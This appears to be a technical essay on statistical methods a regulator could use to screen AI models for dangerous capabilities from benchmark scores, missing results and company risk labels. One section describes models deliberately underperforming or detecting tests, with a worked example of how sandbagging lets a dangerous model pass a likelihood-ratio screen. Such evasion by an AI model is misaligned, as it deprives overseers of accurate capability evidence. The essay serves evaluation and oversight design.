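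| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Best possible true positive rate at that false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes A or B | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Passes A and B | 50% | 10% | 60% |
| Passes A | 60% | 45% | 94% |
| Passes B | 85% | 15% | 85% |

The any-test rule matches the likelihood ratio here, but only at a false positive rate of 50%. With 10 dangerous and 40 safe models, it produces 20 false alarms, compared with six for test B alone. Flagging only models that pass both tests wrongly clears the many dangerous models that fail A.

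False alarms accumulate as evaluators add tests, as with the liver cancer markers. If each of ten independent tests flags 5% of negative models, 40% of those models will pass at least one threshold. If the scores are instead normally distributed with a correlation of 0.7 between every pair of tests, about 19% will. To keep the overall rate at 5% with ten independent tests, the regulator would have to limit each test to flagging about 0.5% of negative models.

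Whether the any-test rule then does better than an average depends on how the danger shows up in the results. Suppose there are ten independent benchmarks with normal scores and a standard deviation of 1, and both rules have an overall false positive rate of 5%:

| How positive models differ from negative ones | Caught by the average | Caught by the any-test rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points higher on all ten benchmarks | 47% | 18% |
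| 2.5 points higher on one benchmark, which varies between models | 20% | 50% |

The average is better than the any-test rule at finding models that are slightly stronger at everything, but worse at finding specialists. Vanschoren worries about one such specialist, a model with middling general scores and one dangerous skill.

A regulator who expects both kinds could average the benchmarks within each field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and flag a model that exceeds the threshold in any field. With two fields and a false positive rate of 2.5% in each, the overall rate could not exceed 5%, whatever the correlation between the fields.

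## What missing benchmark scores do to each kind of score

Most benchmark scores are missing in practice, although the comparisons so far assumed that every AI model has a score on every benchmark. The scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index cover only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, even after Ho and colleagues removed models tested on three or fewer benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks, which cover less than 8% of the pairs.

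A regulator can't drop every model with a missing score, because hardly any would remain. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks. At most 42 models had scores on the same four benchmarks, and at most seven had scores on the same ten.

### Averaging the scores that are available

In the previous section's example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87% on an easy benchmark and 11% on a hard one, and GPT-5 scored 99% and 65%. Their averages are 49% and 82%. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet's developer reports only the easy benchmark, the average of the model's available scores rises to 87%, above GPT-5's 82%.

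This mistake would lead the regulator to an unnecessary assessment, but the opposite mistake is more dangerous. If GPT-5's developer reported only the hard benchmark, the model's average would drop to 65%, which could put it below a threshold it should exceed. Developers who want to impress customers have a reason to publish their highest scores, but a developer who wanted to avoid a full assessment could publish only its results on hard benchmarks.

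Filling each gap with the benchmark's average doesn't solve the problem. If GPT-5 lacked only the hard score, it would get 14% there, the average of the 3%, 11% and 29% that the other three models in that example scored. Its overall score would then be 57%, which is less than o1's 63%.

### Using the joint distribution of the available scores

A regulator can calculate a likelihood ratio without filling in missing scores. The regulator compares how common the reported results are among positive models and among negative ones, and ignores the benchmarks that a model didn't take. In the earlier pass/fail example, a model that fails benchmark A and passes benchmark B has a ratio of 7. If its result on B is missing, the regulator knows only that the model failed A. Since 40% of positive models and 55% of negative ones fail A, the ratio is then 0.73.

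This is an average of the ratios the model might have had. Of the negatives that fail A, 10 in 11 also fail B, which gives a ratio of 0.1, and 1 in 11 passes B, which gives a ratio of 7. Weighting the two ratios by these shares gives 0.73. Filling in the most likely result instead would be a serious error, because it would turn the most suspicious result in the table into the least suspicious. In the population of 10 positives and 40 negatives, about 79% of the models that fail A also fail B, so the regulator would assume this model failed both and give it a ratio of 0.1.

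Sewak and colleagues apply the same principle to continuous scores. Their formula converts each score to a normal scale with a curve h, and describes the dependence between scores with a correlation matrix Σ. Let S be the set of benchmarks that a model has taken. If the model belongs to group d (1 for positives, 0 for negatives), the log likelihood of its scores y is

log φ(h_d,S(y); Σ_d,S) + Σⱼ log h′_dⱼ(yⱼ)

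Here φ is the multivariate normal density with mean zero, and the sum in the second term covers only the benchmarks in S. The regulator gets Σ_d,S by deleting the rows and columns of the missing benchmarks from the full correlation matrix. Subtracting the value for negatives from the value for positives gives the model's log likelihood ratio.

The same expression lets models with missing scores contribute to the fit. The statistician sums it over all the models in a group, using each model's own S, and chooses the curves and correlations that maximize the total. A model with only three scores still provides information about three curves and three correlations.

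Ordinary logistic regression is less convenient than fitting the joint distribution, because the right weight for one benchmark depends on which others are present. Take the earlier pair of normal benchmarks with a correlation of 0.7, where positives score 1.5 points higher than negatives on A and 0.5 points higher on the other. Each extra point on A adds 2.25 to the log likelihood ratio when both scores are available, but 1.5 when only A is. With ten benchmarks, a regulator using logistic regression would have to fit separate weights for each of the 1,023 possible combinations of available scores, while a single fit of the joint distribution provides the weights for all of them.

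Sewak and colleagues tested their method on simulated samples of 200 people, half of them sick. When they deleted 30%, 50% or 70% of the values of two of the four markers at random, the method lost a negligible amount of AUC. Dropping everyone with a missing value also worked fairly well, with a median loss below 5% when half the values of each of the two markers were missing, though it would have left only about 50 people. But these data were normal with equal correlations, which is the easiest case. The researchers also deleted values only from the data used for fitting, and tested the scores on people who had all four markers.

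Accuracy usually suffers more when a new case is missing a score. Doctors can calculate the risk of Down's syndrome without oestriol by leaving its mean, standard deviation and correlations out of the distributions fitted by Wald and colleagues, who estimate that this lowers the detection rate from 61% to 55% at a false positive rate of 5%.

AI benchmark data are also much sparser than the simulated data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that two benchmarks often have only 5 to 12 models in common. A regulator would have to split those models into positives and negatives before estimating a correlation in each group.

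### What a one-factor index assumes about a missing score

A one-factor index such as Epoch AI's estimates a model's ability from its available scores, then uses that estimate to predict its scores on the other benchmarks. This corrects the worst error in the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would get an estimated ability of 1.97 from its 87% on the easy benchmark alone, with a predicted 11% on the hard one, so it would stay well below GPT-5.

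However, the estimate can be very imprecise. GPT-5's 99% on the easy benchmark implies an ability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 65% on the hard benchmark. If it had scored 98%, its estimated ability would be 2.47 and its predicted score 47%. In Zhu's similar index, the standard error of a model's ability ranges from 0.033 to 3.337.

Zhu uses the index to study prices, and one of the corrections for this uncertainty pulls each model's estimate towards the average of models that entered the market in the same month. An estimate with a typical standard error, 0.135, keeps about 94% of its distance from that average, while the least certain estimate keeps about 2%. This makes sense for a price index, but in a screen it would make a model with hardly any scores look ordinary, when the regulator should be asking for more tests.

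Even a precise index can miss a specialist, such as the virology-trained model in the previous section. If its developer published only mathematics and programming results, the index would predict an ordinary virology score. That prediction would be about right for most models with the same published results, but too low for the specialist, the model the regulator most needs to find.

More sophisticated predictions have the same limitation. A predicted score is calculated from a model's other scores, so it adds no new information about that model. Predicted scores can still help the regulator indirectly, by letting researchers use hundreds of incompletely assessed models to learn how benchmarks are related.

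### How accurately researchers can predict missing scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to predict missing benchmark scores. It converts percentages to log odds, starts from the averages for the model and the benchmark, and adds a correction based on two factors learned from the whole table. The main pattern in the completed table is general ability. The second separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition mathematics and web research. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, is near one extreme of this second pattern, so a one-factor index would miss part of what determines its scores.

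When the researchers hid half of each model's scores at random, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 percentage points. It put two models in the right order on a benchmark 84% of the time across all pairs, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least five points apart.

They also tested it on 27 new models, using only older models to learn the patterns. The reported median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. But these medians count each known score as a prediction with no error. Models in the table have 31 scores on average, so with ten known, an overall median of 2.6 means that roughly three-quarters of the actual predictions were off by more than 2.6 points.

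Rare, large errors matter most in screening, but they also barely affect a median. Prediction errors varied about 40-fold between models and tended to be larger for weaker models, for models unlike any other in the table and for benchmarks with few published scores. A model with an unusual dangerous skill could easily have an unusual set of results, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say BenchPress can't reliably predict such a model's scores.

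*CollabEval* (2026) describes a related method that predicts a model's results on individual prompts it hasn't been run on, then corrects the predictions for bias. The correction needs some real results from the same model, so the method is better suited to shortening a benchmark than to replacing one that a developer left out.

All these error figures come from hiding published scores and predicting them. Researchers can't measure the error on naturally missing scores because, as *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) points out, they don't know the true values. If developers withhold unusual results, the predictions will be worse for the missing scores than for the hidden ones.

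### When a gap is itself evidence

*The Effect of Multiple Imputation of Routine Pathology Variables on Laboratory Diagnosis* (Menon, Lidbury and Richardson, 2022) explains the three kinds of missing data that statisticians distinguish. Data are missing completely at random if the gaps are unrelated to any of the values, as when a computer crashes during a test. They are missing at random if the gaps depend only on other recorded values, as when older models lack scores on newer benchmarks and the models' release dates are known. Otherwise they are missing not at random, as when a developer runs a test and withholds the result because it looks bad.

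The calculation of 0.73 above assumed that developers were equally likely to omit B for positive and negative models. Suppose instead that they omit it for 60% of positives and 20% of negatives, whatever the scores. The omission then multiplies the ratio by 3, to about 2.2, which turns mild evidence of safety into mild evidence of danger. Developers report B for the other 40% of positives and 80% of negatives, so reporting it is evidence of safety and halves the ratio. For a model that passes only B, the ratio falls from 7 to 3.5.

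Whether a score is omitted may also depend on the score itself. The next table shows how much the reason for the omission matters when a model failed A and has no result for B.

| Why results on B are missing | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Chance | 0.73 |
| Developers omit B for 60% of positives and 20% of negatives | 2.2 |
| Developers omit 60% of fails and 10% of passes | 0.21 |
| Developers omit 60% of passes and 10% of fails | 2.7 |

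A developer who wants good publicity would behave as in the third row, and one who wants to avoid scrutiny would behave as in the fourth. The published scores can't show which row is right, because that depends on the missing results. To find out, the regulator would need to run B on some of the models whose developers omitted it and assess those models fully.

A gap can be informative, as it was in Menon and colleagues' study of blood tests from 10,774 patients in Canberra, 672 of whom tested positive for hepatitis C. The result for ALT, a liver enzyme, was missing for 18.7% of the negative patients but only 4.5% of the positive ones. A missing result had a likelihood ratio of about 0.24, probably because doctors order liver tests when they already suspect a problem. Menon and colleagues filled the gaps by multiple imputation, which replaces each missing value with several plausible ones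 and pools the results. This reflects the uncertainty better than a single guess, but it assumes that data are missing at random, so it doesn't use the gap as evidence.

A regulator could use a missing score as evidence by treating "not reported" as a third result, alongside pass and fail. But ten benchmarks would then have 59,049 combinations of results instead of 1,024. The likelihood ratios could also change once developers learned that the regulator was counting omissions.

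### What developers leave out

Developers choose which results to advertise. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks they found, 63% appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 39% appeared in only one release. They conclude that developers use benchmarks more to tell a favourable story than to allow comparison. However, they excluded model cards, which are more technical and often include more safety results.

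Outsiders rarely supply missing scores. According to *Evaluation Cards* (2026), 98.2% of 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party.

Scores are missing more often for safety benchmarks than for general ability benchmarks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that almost all leading developers report results on general benchmarks, but far fewer do so on benchmarks for responsible AI, which cover safety, fairness and similar subjects. According to AI News, most entries in the report's table of responsible AI benchmarks are empty, and only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems it is meant to address.

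The scores that developers do publish seem fairly accurate, at least on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test itself on one model from each company, and its results for Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within two percentage points of the developers' own. On this benchmark, missing scores are probably a bigger problem than false ones. Neither Epoch's tests nor the developers' would detect a model that deliberately underperforms, which the next section discusses.

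Some missing results are published later. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers published 87% of their social-impact evaluations when they released a model and 13% afterwards, and that the later reports tended to be more thorough. Fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after its release. A regulator who wants to screen models before release has to do so without these later results.

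None of these studies compares omissions for dangerous models with omissions for harmless ones. They show that developers report scores selectively, but not whether a missing score should make a regulator more or less suspicious, so the 60% and 20% in the example are only illustrative.

### Requiring a fixed panel

The simplest remedy is to require the same set of benchmarks for every model. The average then means the same thing for each model, and a regulator can estimate a likelihood ratio without guessing why scores are missing. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, used one set of tests for every model. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found incomplete results for only 181 of its 4,576 models, about 4%. The gaps appeared unrelated to a model's size, publication date or overall performance, so Kearns could reasonably drop those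 models.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos estimate that running many benchmarks can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, which is still little compared with a laboratory trial lasting weeks. Their results also suggest that a short panel can measure general ability well. Five benchmarks of science, general knowledge, programming and abstract puzzles were enough to recover the other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points, though this figure again counts the known scores as having no error. But the researchers chose these five to predict other benchmark scores rather than to identify dangerous models, so a screening panel also needs direct tests of the relevant skills, such as virology or hacking, where a regulator's wrong guess about a score would do the most harm.

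As the benchmarks in a fixed panel saturate, the regulator has to replace them, which leaves old and new models with scores on different benchmarks. Running both sets of benchmarks on the same models for a while would show how their scores are related.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) suggests that developers publish, before testing, an indicative list of the results that would signal a substantial increase in a model's risk. A result missing from the final report would then be obvious, and the regulator could ask for it or run the benchmark itself.

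## Which models count as dangerous, and how few there are to learn from

To estimate a likelihood ratio, a regulator needs to know which AI models are dangerous as well as their benchmark scores. That information could come from companies' decisions, trials of how much a model helps people, or cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for models to attack. Each source covers only a few models so far, and a model can count as dangerous by one standard but not by another.

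### What companies have decided

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known weapons, and CB-2 if it could help expert teams make weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) finds that OpenAI's High level for biology and Google DeepMind's only biological threshold describe roughly the same danger as CB-1. OpenAI's Critical level is closer to CB-2.

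Many of the positive labels are precautionary. Anthropic applied its CB-1 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not clearly rule out the risk, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High capability while saying that it lacked "definitive evidence". A likelihood ratio fitted to such labels would predict when a company stops being sure that a model is safe, which may happen well before the model could help anyone build a weapon.

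The negative labels are doubtful too. In June 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same decision on Mythos 5.1 in September, again with some uncertainty.

Part of the problem is how the thresholds are worded. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in April that many models already cross the CB-2 threshold if it is read literally, but that a literal reading misses the risks the company cares about. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 got less than 25% for defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often used words such as "severe"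 without a way to measure them.

Companies also don't have the same thresholds. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High for cybersecurity. Anthropic's Mythos Preview outperformed it on the same cyber range that month but got no label, because Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold.

### Trials of how much a model helps

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring the danger itself. Anterola and colleagues report that in Anthropic's trials, experts using Claude Opus 4 wrote laboratory protocols that scored 1.82 times as high as those of experts without it. For Claude Opus 4.5 the ratio was 1.97, just below the warning threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 helped slightly less than Opus 4.5. Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be noise, and the ratio for Opus 4.5 could have reached 2 with a slightly different group of experts.

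The choice of threshold can also settle the result in advance. Ho and Berg examined another of Anthropic's trials, in which people with only the internet scored 25% and the threshold was five times that score, or 125%. If the maximum score is 100%, no model could be positive.

Trials with novices have had very different results depending on the task. In the eight-week laboratory trial described at the start, novices with AI did about 1.4 times as well as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have slightly hindered people or more than doubled their success. In the trial with computer-based tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. The laboratory trial also let people use several models, so its results can't show whether any one of them is dangerous.

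### Cyber ranges

Cybersecurity has a better label. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture. Anterola and colleagues list the results for six models:

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
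| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

The proposed definition counts a model as positive if it can complete the whole attack within a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The budget matters because models get further with more tokens, and there is no sign yet of a limit. GPT-4o's average comes from a budget of only 10 million tokens.

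Ten runs are too few for a reliable label. A model that completes the attack 20% of the time, as GPT-5.5 did, would fail all ten runs about 11% of the time, and a regulator would wrongly label it negative. With 30 runs, that chance falls to about 0.1%. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent the opposite error, labeling a model positive because of one lucky run, by requiring the lower end of a 95% interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets this requirement. For example, one completion in ten runs gives an interval from 0.25% to 44.5%.

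They conclude that no single biological evaluation is equivalent to this cybersecurity range, which covers a whole attack, still leaves room for models to improve and directly estimates how often a model succeeds. Biological benchmarks mostly test planning and some laboratory knowledge, and none of those they reviewed specifically tests delivery of a weapon. Anthropic's expert trials come closest to matching the range, but they aren't standardised and outsiders can't repeat them. Researchers also have no record of biological attacks to check the results against, whereas cybersecurity researchers have years of data on break-ins. The range has gaps too, since every model starts from the same point inside the simulation and no other group has replicated the results.

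### How many models have each label

The next table counts models with a clear result in Anterola and colleagues' tables or in the companies' announcements up to September 2026. The counts are minimums, because companies have also assessed other models.

| Label | Positive models | Negative models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower biological threshold (CB-1, High or Google's equivalent) | 10 | 2 |
| Higher biological threshold (CB-2 or Critical) | 0 | 5 |
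| OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold | 1 | 2 |
| Experts at least doubled their score | 0 | 3 |
| Full completion of the cyber range | 2 | 4 |

Eight of the ten positives in the first row are Anthropic's Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, and the other two are GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The one model at the Critical cyber level is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first at that level. Some decisions don't fit either column. For example, Anthropic judged, with uncertainty, that Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

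No models are positive at the higher biological threshold, so nobody can estimate a likelihood ratio for it. On the cyber range, both positives are newer than all four negatives, so ranking the models by release date alone would give an AUC of 1. Even a random score would rank both positives above all four negatives one time in 15.

### When the label comes from the benchmarks

OpenAI used test results and expert assessments to reach its decision about Astra's cyber capabilities. This is a sensible way to make a safety decision, but using that decision to measure how well the same tests predict danger would be circular.

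Suppose that, in the earlier example with two pass/fail benchmarks, a company labels a model positive whenever it passes B. On average, about 8.5 of 10 dangerous models and 6 of 40 harmless ones would get the label, so about 41% of the models labelled positive would be harmless. Benchmark B would then seem perfect, with an AUC of 1 instead of its true 0.85, and A would seem to add nothing. More data would not correct this, because the labelling errors depend on the result of B, unlike the random errors in the simulations with wrong labels.

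Removing B from the panel only partly solves the problem, because any benchmark that correlates with B would still look better than it is. The circularity is weaker when the label depends on a different kind of evidence. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the company used both human-run and automated evaluations. A regulator could ask companies to record which results influenced each decision, and exclude those tests from the panel.

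### Why 59 positives are necessary

Suppose that a regulator has a screening score and wants a threshold that misses at most 5% of positive models. The most cautious choice that still uses the data is the lowest score among the known positives. This threshold misses too many only if every known positive happens to come from the top 95% of all positives. For n independent positives, the probability of that is 0.95 to the power n. To be 95% confident that the threshold is good enough, the regulator needs

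0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 ≈ 58.4

or at least 59 positives. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derive the general rule. It works for any continuous score, whether an average or a likelihood ratio, and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. A poor score gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its threshold has to be lower and it raises more false alarms.

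| Independent positives | Highest miss rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The regulator must also keep these positives separate from those it used to fit the score. Tong and colleagues' standard procedure uses half for each purpose, which would mean 118 positives in total. With exactly 59 for the threshold, the regulator has to set it at the lowest score among them, even if that score is unusually low. To use the second-lowest score instead, the regulator would need 93 positives for the threshold.

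A more obvious method is to choose the threshold that misses 5% of the known positives. Tong and colleagues tried the equivalent on 1,000 simulated datasets, each with about 500 cases from the class whose error rate they wanted to limit. The true error rate was above 5% about half the time, and cross-validation didn't help. The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a regulator who wants to guarantee a false positive rate of at most 5% needs at least 59 negatives.

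*Neyman-Pearson classification* (Tong, Xia and colleagues, 2018) shows how to set a threshold with fewer examples. In one lung cancer dataset, the rarer type had only 31 patients, too few for the general rule to give a 5% guarantee. If the scores follow a normal distribution, researchers can instead calculate a threshold from the estimated mean and spread, which requires no minimum number of examples.

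However, a small sample leads to more false alarms. With ten positives, a standard formula for normal data puts the threshold about 2.9 standard deviations below their mean, compared with 1.6 if the distribution were known. If negatives average two standard deviations below positives, the regulator would typically flag 82% of them instead of 36%. The calculation also assumes that the normal curve fits the lowest-scoring positives, and a sample of ten may not include any of those.

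### Models from the same family

The 59 positives must be independent, but models from one company usually aren't. Successive versions tend to share training data and methods, and sometimes an underlying model. If one version scores lower on a benchmark than its level of danger would suggest, the next probably will too.

Suppose that m models from one family have results with a correlation of ρ. For estimating an average, they are worth

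m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, the eight Claude models at the lower biological threshold are worth about 1.8 independent models and the two GPT models about 1.3. The ten positives therefore carry about as much information as three. In the extreme case where all models in a family behave identically, 59 positives from six families would give only 26% confidence instead of 95%.

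A likelihood ratio could also reflect a company's style instead of danger. If most known positives are Claude models, a flexible likelihood ratio may be high for any model with Claude's usual strengths and weaknesses, and low for a dangerous model with different ones. The average doesn't have this problem because its weights don't depend on the labels.

Random cross-validation would overstate how well a score works on a new company's models. If Claude Opus 4.6 is in the fitting data and Opus 4.7 is in the test data, the score can do well because the two models are similar. Holding out every Claude model at once gives a better estimate.

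Some of the most capable models are also missing from public data. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies use their strongest models internally for weeks or months before release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. Staff may also have versions without the usual safeguards. A regulator who relies on public models will get data on some dangerous models late and will never get data on others.

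### Scores fitted to last year's models

Even with enough labels, the likelihood ratio for a given score can go out of date. Suppose negative models averaged 40 on a benchmark last year and positive models averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 10 in both groups. A score of 60 then had a likelihood ratio of about 7.4. This year, developers have trained on similar questions, which raised both averages by 15 points without changing which models count as dangerous. A score of 60 now has a ratio of about 0.37, so it is evidence of safety. A threshold that flagged 5% of last year's negatives would flag 44% of this year's.

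In this case, the regulator can fix the error by moving the threshold, because higher scores still mean more danger. The same is true of a weighted sum of several benchmarks if both groups improve by the same amount on each one, since Fisher's weights depend on the differences between the groups' averages, not on how high those averages are. A plain average needs the same correction. But a curved likelihood ratio that peaks at a middling score, as in an earlier example, could clear a whole new generation because its models score higher than any earlier positives.

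The groups often improve unequally because the strongest models reach the maximum score first. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on three biological tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. All eight beat the median human expert on every task. Two models got perfect marks in every run when writing the robot code, as did Claude Opus 4.6 when designing DNA fragments. A threshold at the median expert's level would flag all eight models, and a task that every model passes would give a likelihood ratio of 1.

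A one-factor index works better with new benchmarks, but the regulator still needs recent labels to know at what score models become dangerous. Those labels can be slow to arrive. The laboratory trial with novices took about two months, roughly the time between Claude Opus 4.6, which never completed the cyber range, and Mythos Preview, which completed it in six out of ten runs.

### Models that do worse than they could

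A model may underperform on a test deliberately or because it detects that it is being tested. Anterola and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Opus 4.6 seemed less helpful than Opus 4.5. Such underperformance is hard to tell from a real lack of ability, and its effect on a screening score depends on how the score combines benchmark results.

The earlier pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, and positive models score 1.5 points higher than negative ones on A and 0.5 points higher on B. A model that could score 2 on A and 1 on B would rank in the top 5% of negatives on the average and the top 2% on the likelihood ratio. If it scores 0 on A instead, it drops to the top 29% on the average and the top 74% on the likelihood ratio. Its rank falls less on the average because its score on B still counts as a sign of ability. The likelihood ratio gives B a negative weight, so a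 poor result on A and a decent one on B count as strong evidence of safety.

A likelihood ratio could treat this pattern as suspicious, but only if it were fitted to dangerous models that had underperformed and then revealed their ability on another test, and nobody has a large set of those. A one-factor index would change little if a model underperformed on one of many benchmarks, and it also predicts the model's score on that benchmark. A large gap between the predicted and actual scores is a reason to test again, but it isn't proof of underperformance. In the example, about 16% of negative models with a score of 1 on B would get 0 or less on A without underperforming. If a model underperforms equally on every benchmark, all of these scores fall together, and the regulator has to rely on other evidence.

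Refusals cause a similar but more visible error. Liu and colleagues asked eight models to disguise DNA sequences so that a supplier's safety checks would miss them, and three refused every time. Counting refusals as zero makes a capable model look weak, but dropping them leaves these three with no score. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5, OpenAI switched off its biological content filter, but the model still refused many of the tasks in a protein-design test. Some refusals included partly correct answers. A regulator therefore needs access to versions trained to refuse less, as well as versions without filters.

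### Scores that never fall when a result improves

In the two-benchmark table, models that pass only B have a likelihood ratio of 7, and those that pass both have a ratio of 5. Suppose a regulator can tolerate a false positive rate of 5% and flags only the models that pass B and fail A. A developer with such a model can avoid a full assessment by training it to pass A as well. The model is no less dangerous, but the regulator no longer flags it. If every developer did this, the regulator's rule would catch no dangerous models.

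The regulator can prevent this with a monotone constraint, under which a better result on any benchmark never lowers the score. In this example, the constrained score is the same for all models that pass B, whether or not they pass A. These models include 85% of the positives and 15% of the negatives, so their likelihood ratio is about 5.7. At a false positive rate of 5%, the regulator flags a random third of them and catches 28% of the positives, compared with 35% using the unconstrained ratio. At a false positive rate of 15%, the regulator catches 85% with either score. The constraint lowers the AUC only from 0.871 to 0.866.

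Ruling out negative weights can reduce detection more when a benchmark is useful mainly as a correction for general ability. For the normal benchmarks in the underperformance example, the best weighted sum without negative weights gives B zero weight, leaving only A. At a false positive rate of 5%, it catches 44% of the positives instead of 52%.

The constraint rules out many of the odd shapes that a flexible method might fit to ten positives. It also prevents a score from clearing future models because their benchmark results are too high. It doesn't remove the incentive to underperform, because any score that rises with better results also falls with worse ones. The plain average already meets the constraint if a higher score on each benchmark means more ability.

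### A test that regulators could run

Regulators could compare these scores now in cybersecurity, where an outside label exists. Some newer models would probably add to the two known positives on the range. OpenAI says that a model is Critical if it can carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from only a high-level goal, or find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Astra met the standard. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks. The test would work as follows:

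1. Choose about eight benchmarks and run all of them on every model, with the same tools and token budget. Leave out the range itself and any test that helped to decide the labels.
2. Have an outside body run each model at least 30 times on the range, using versions with few safeguards. Record the number of completions as well as the label.
3. Fix the details of the four scores in advance. They are a plain average of standardised results, a weighted sum shrunk heavily towards equal weights, a one-factor index, and a simple likelihood ratio with a monotone constraint.
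4. Hold out all the models from one company, fit the scores on the rest, and score the held-out models. Repeat this for each company.
5. Set each score's threshold so that it flags the same share of held-out negatives, such as 10%, and count how many positives it catches.

Each round of fitting produces scores on a slightly different scale. To make them comparable, the regulator can replace each held-out model's score with the share of negatives in the fitting data that score at least as high. The negatives should also be recent, because if most of them are old, weak models, every score will separate them from the dangerous models almost perfectly, as the release date did above.

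Only positives that one score catches and the other misses help to decide between the two. If the scores were equally good, each such model would be equally likely to favour either one. Six such models would all favour the same score by chance about 3% of the time, and five would do so about 6% of the time. To pass the usual 5% standard, the likelihood ratio would therefore have to catch at least six positives that the average missed, and miss none that the average caught. Those six would also need to come from different families to count as independent.

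That may take several years of new models. Until then, the regulator can calculate all four scores for each new model before its range results arrive, and publish the predictions. This also tests whether scores fitted to older models still work on newer ones.
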